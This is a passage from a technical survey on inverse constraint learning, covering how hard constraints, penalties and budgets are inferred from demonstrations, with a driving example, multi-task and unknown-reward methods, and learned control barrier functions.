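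A budget constraint and a hard constraint with lapses both pass the same test, but lowering the stakes can distinguish them. If the shortcut is worth only 3, a driver with a budget has little reason to use it there, but an inattentive driver who misses the sign will still end up on the shortcut. This works only if lapses are of that kind, because drivers who forget the rule but still compare the routes would also avoid a bad shortcut.

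The test requires recordings of comparable drivers at different stakes, and knowledge of how much the stakes changed. The rule must also stay the same. If the shortcut becomes valuable because a bridge has collapsed, the police may stop issuing fines, and a rush of drivers onto the shortcut would not show anything about the usual penalty. The lapse rate may also change, because people in a hurry probably miss more signs. An analyst who assumed it was constant would then count some of those mistakes as deliberate.

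However much a shortcut is worth, a record of drivers who all avoid it gives only a lower limit on the penalty, because a large enough penalty would also fit the record. Suppose a hundred drivers all avoid the shortcut when it is worth 15. If the penalty were below about 9.2, the chance of this happening would be less than 5 per cent. At a value of 10, the same record would exclude only penalties below about 4.2, so raising the value by 5 raises the limit by 5. Reaching a limit of 9.2 at a value of 10 would take about 14,600 drivers, all avoiding the shortcut.

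### Many tasks, one rule

Changing an environment to test demonstrators, such as by rearranging a city's roads to test drivers, is often impractical. Recordings of different tasks in the same environment can provide some of the same variation, because each task changes what the demonstrator would gain by breaking the rule. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up.

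Their method assumes the reward for each task is known and looks for one cost function c shared by all the tasks, with a separate multiplier λₖ for each task k. Hugessen and colleagues could absorb the multiplier into the cost because there was only one task. A single cost function can't absorb ten different multipliers, so the multiplier becomes useful again here.

One way to run the stakes test on such data is to compare the separate multipliers. If 1 per cent of drivers use the shortcut both when it is worth 10 and when it is worth 15, the fitted multipliers are 5.3 and 10.3. If the share instead rises from 1 per cent at 10 to 60 per cent at 15, the multiplier is 5.3 in both cases. The multipliers should be equal across tasks if the rule is a penalty, and should rise with the stakes if it is a hard constraint with lapses, or a budget. Kim and colleagues' method doesn't test this, because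 they assume that the rule is a constraint and so let the multipliers differ from the start.

Their other reason for using several tasks was that a learner given only one tends to forbid everything the demonstrator had no reason to do. In their main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze from the left side to various cells on the right. It could walk through the walls, at a cost of 1 per step, and the learner didn't know where the walls were. A network trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

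This is good evidence that varied destinations show *where* a rule applies, though they reveal less about how firm it is. The robot went to different places in the ten tasks, but the demonstrators always had to obey the walls, and nobody raised the reward to see whether they would go through one.

Kim and colleagues also prove that identifying the cost function exactly requires as many different demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, which is 648 for a grid of 81 cells with eight moves. Each demonstrator must be optimal and use the whole budget, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Even then, the cost function is unique only up to scale, so the size of the cost doesn't show how severe the rule is.

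They regard this goal as unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, then with enough of them the learned rule leads to nearly the same safety and reward as the demonstrators achieve, averaged over new tasks. A ban and a penalty differ most in emergencies, but these can be too rare to affect the average much. If one trip in a thousand is a drive to hospital, a method can get every such trip wrong and still have nearly the same average.

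### When the rewards are unknown too

The stakes test requires knowing what each demonstrator had to gain. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop this requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They first show that a penalty shared by all the demonstrators may not exist, even when the rewards are known, so one can't simply learn it.

For example, suppose all drivers choosing among the three routes are perfect optimisers who may use the shortcut on at most one trip in a hundred. The shortcut is worth 10 to ordinary drivers and 15 to those in a hurry, and the detour is worth 9 to both. Both groups will take the shortcut on one trip in a hundred and the detour on the rest. A penalty explains this mixture only if it makes the two routes equally good, which requires a penalty of 1 for the first group and 6 for the second, so no single penalty fits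 both. Under a hard constraint that bans the shortcut entirely, a single penalty can fit both groups, because any penalty above 6 would keep them all off the shortcut.

Lindner and colleagues' own method, CoCoRL, records the average features of each demonstrator's trips, such as speed or time spent in a certain area, and allows the learner any mixture of those averages, without trying to explain the behaviour. If every demonstrator stayed within the true budgets, every mixture does too. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

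On the three routes, if some drivers always take the detour and others always take the longer route, the learner may combine the two in any proportion but may not use the shortcut, whether the drivers avoided it because of a ban, a fine or potholes. If one group used the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips, the learner may use it up to that often, even if those trips were lapses. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The method has this weakness because it makes so few assumptions, but with enough varied and nearly optimal demonstrators the loss in performance shrinks to zero on tasks of the same kind.

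Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with methods that learn a penalty, using grids in which a budget limited visits to certain cells. CoCoRL's policies were always safe, but none of the penalty methods learned safe policies, including one given the demonstrators' true rewards. In a driving simulator, the researchers trained on left and right turns at a junction, then tested on driving straight ahead. The penalty method's policies usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but broke rules that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers reused the penalty on the new task, and they suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe, though sometimes only because the program found no allowed policy and defaulted to stopping before the junction.

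These experiments support the survey's warning about reusing penalties, but they aren't evidence about what real drivers do. The simulated demonstrators obeyed budgets by design, so a method that assumed penalties was bound to be at a disadvantage.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also deals with unknown rewards, by learning each group's preferences along with the bans that all groups share. (In its experiments, the procedure divides the log-likelihood by the number of demonstrations, which removes the problem described earlier of a threshold that becomes easier to pass with more data.)

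Allowing for separate preferences made the inferred rules only slightly more accurate. Across 50 sets of demonstrations from two kinds of traveller, a version with two groups found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden cells, compared with 93.5 per cent for a version that treated everybody alike. The results varied between sets by far more than this difference of two percentage points.

The test also shows that unknown rewards make it harder to tell a rule from a dislike. Water was forbidden, but both kinds of traveller also disliked it, and the algorithm learned both a ban on water and a negative weight for it. A strong enough dislike would have kept the travellers out of the water without any ban. According to the paper, the method can't infer speed limits that drivers occasionally break.

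### States from which it is too late to stop

A result from 2025 suggests that the learned constraint usually covers more than the places a demonstrator refuses to enter. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) summarises a proof from *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Qadri and colleagues. If the demonstrator follows a maximum-entropy policy, or carries out several tasks under the same constraint, an ideal method will infer the whole *backward reachable set*, which contains the failure states and every state from which failure is unavoidable.

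Suppose the only rule is not to hit a wall. A car travelling at 100 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop. A careful driver will never be 40 metres from the wall at that speed, although being there breaks no rule. In unlimited recordings from a maximum-entropy driver, every state that belongs to some permitted trip eventually appears. The only missing states are those that can't be part of any permitted trip, such as being 40 metres away at 100 km/h. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds such states to the constraints by design when it forbids moves that are certain to lead to a dead end. A neural network also includes them, but doesn't distinguish failures from states that lead to failure.

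The learned rule therefore depends on the car as well as the driver. A lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h. The car's rule allows that speed 60 metres from the wall, so the lorry could follow the rule and still hit the wall. A vehicle with better brakes would slow down earlier than it needs to. This is a serious objection to the idea, common since the first papers, that constraints transfer more easily than rewards because they describe the world and not the task. The objection matters much less if the learner has the same brakes as the demonstrator, since the learner then has to avoid the larger set anyway.

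Yang and Sibai make use of this. They want to train a *control barrier function*, which is a function B of the state that is positive where the system is safe and has to satisfy

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha\big(B(x)\big)\ge 0$$

for at least one available control u in every state x. Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling as it reaches zero, so a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. For the car, B could be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A safety filter then takes whatever control the driver or program proposes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

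A barrier function needs a region where the system can stay indefinitely, and the largest such region is everything outside the backward reachable set. Yang and Sibai start with a reference controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety. They train one network to distinguish states in the demonstrations from states that the current filtered controller visits. They then use this network to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and train the barrier function on those labels. In four simulations, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, their method did better than two existing ones and about as well as a barrier function trained with the correct labels.

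The method depends on demonstrators following the reference controller except where safety prevents it. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that if demonstrators deviate for any other reason, the method will treat some of the states they skipped as unsafe, which is the pothole problem again. Yang and Sibai also had to choose how high the first network's output must be for a state to count as unsafe, and they used 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the simulation.

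A barrier function also cannot represent a penalty, so if drivers avoided a road because of a fine, the filter will treat the road as closed.
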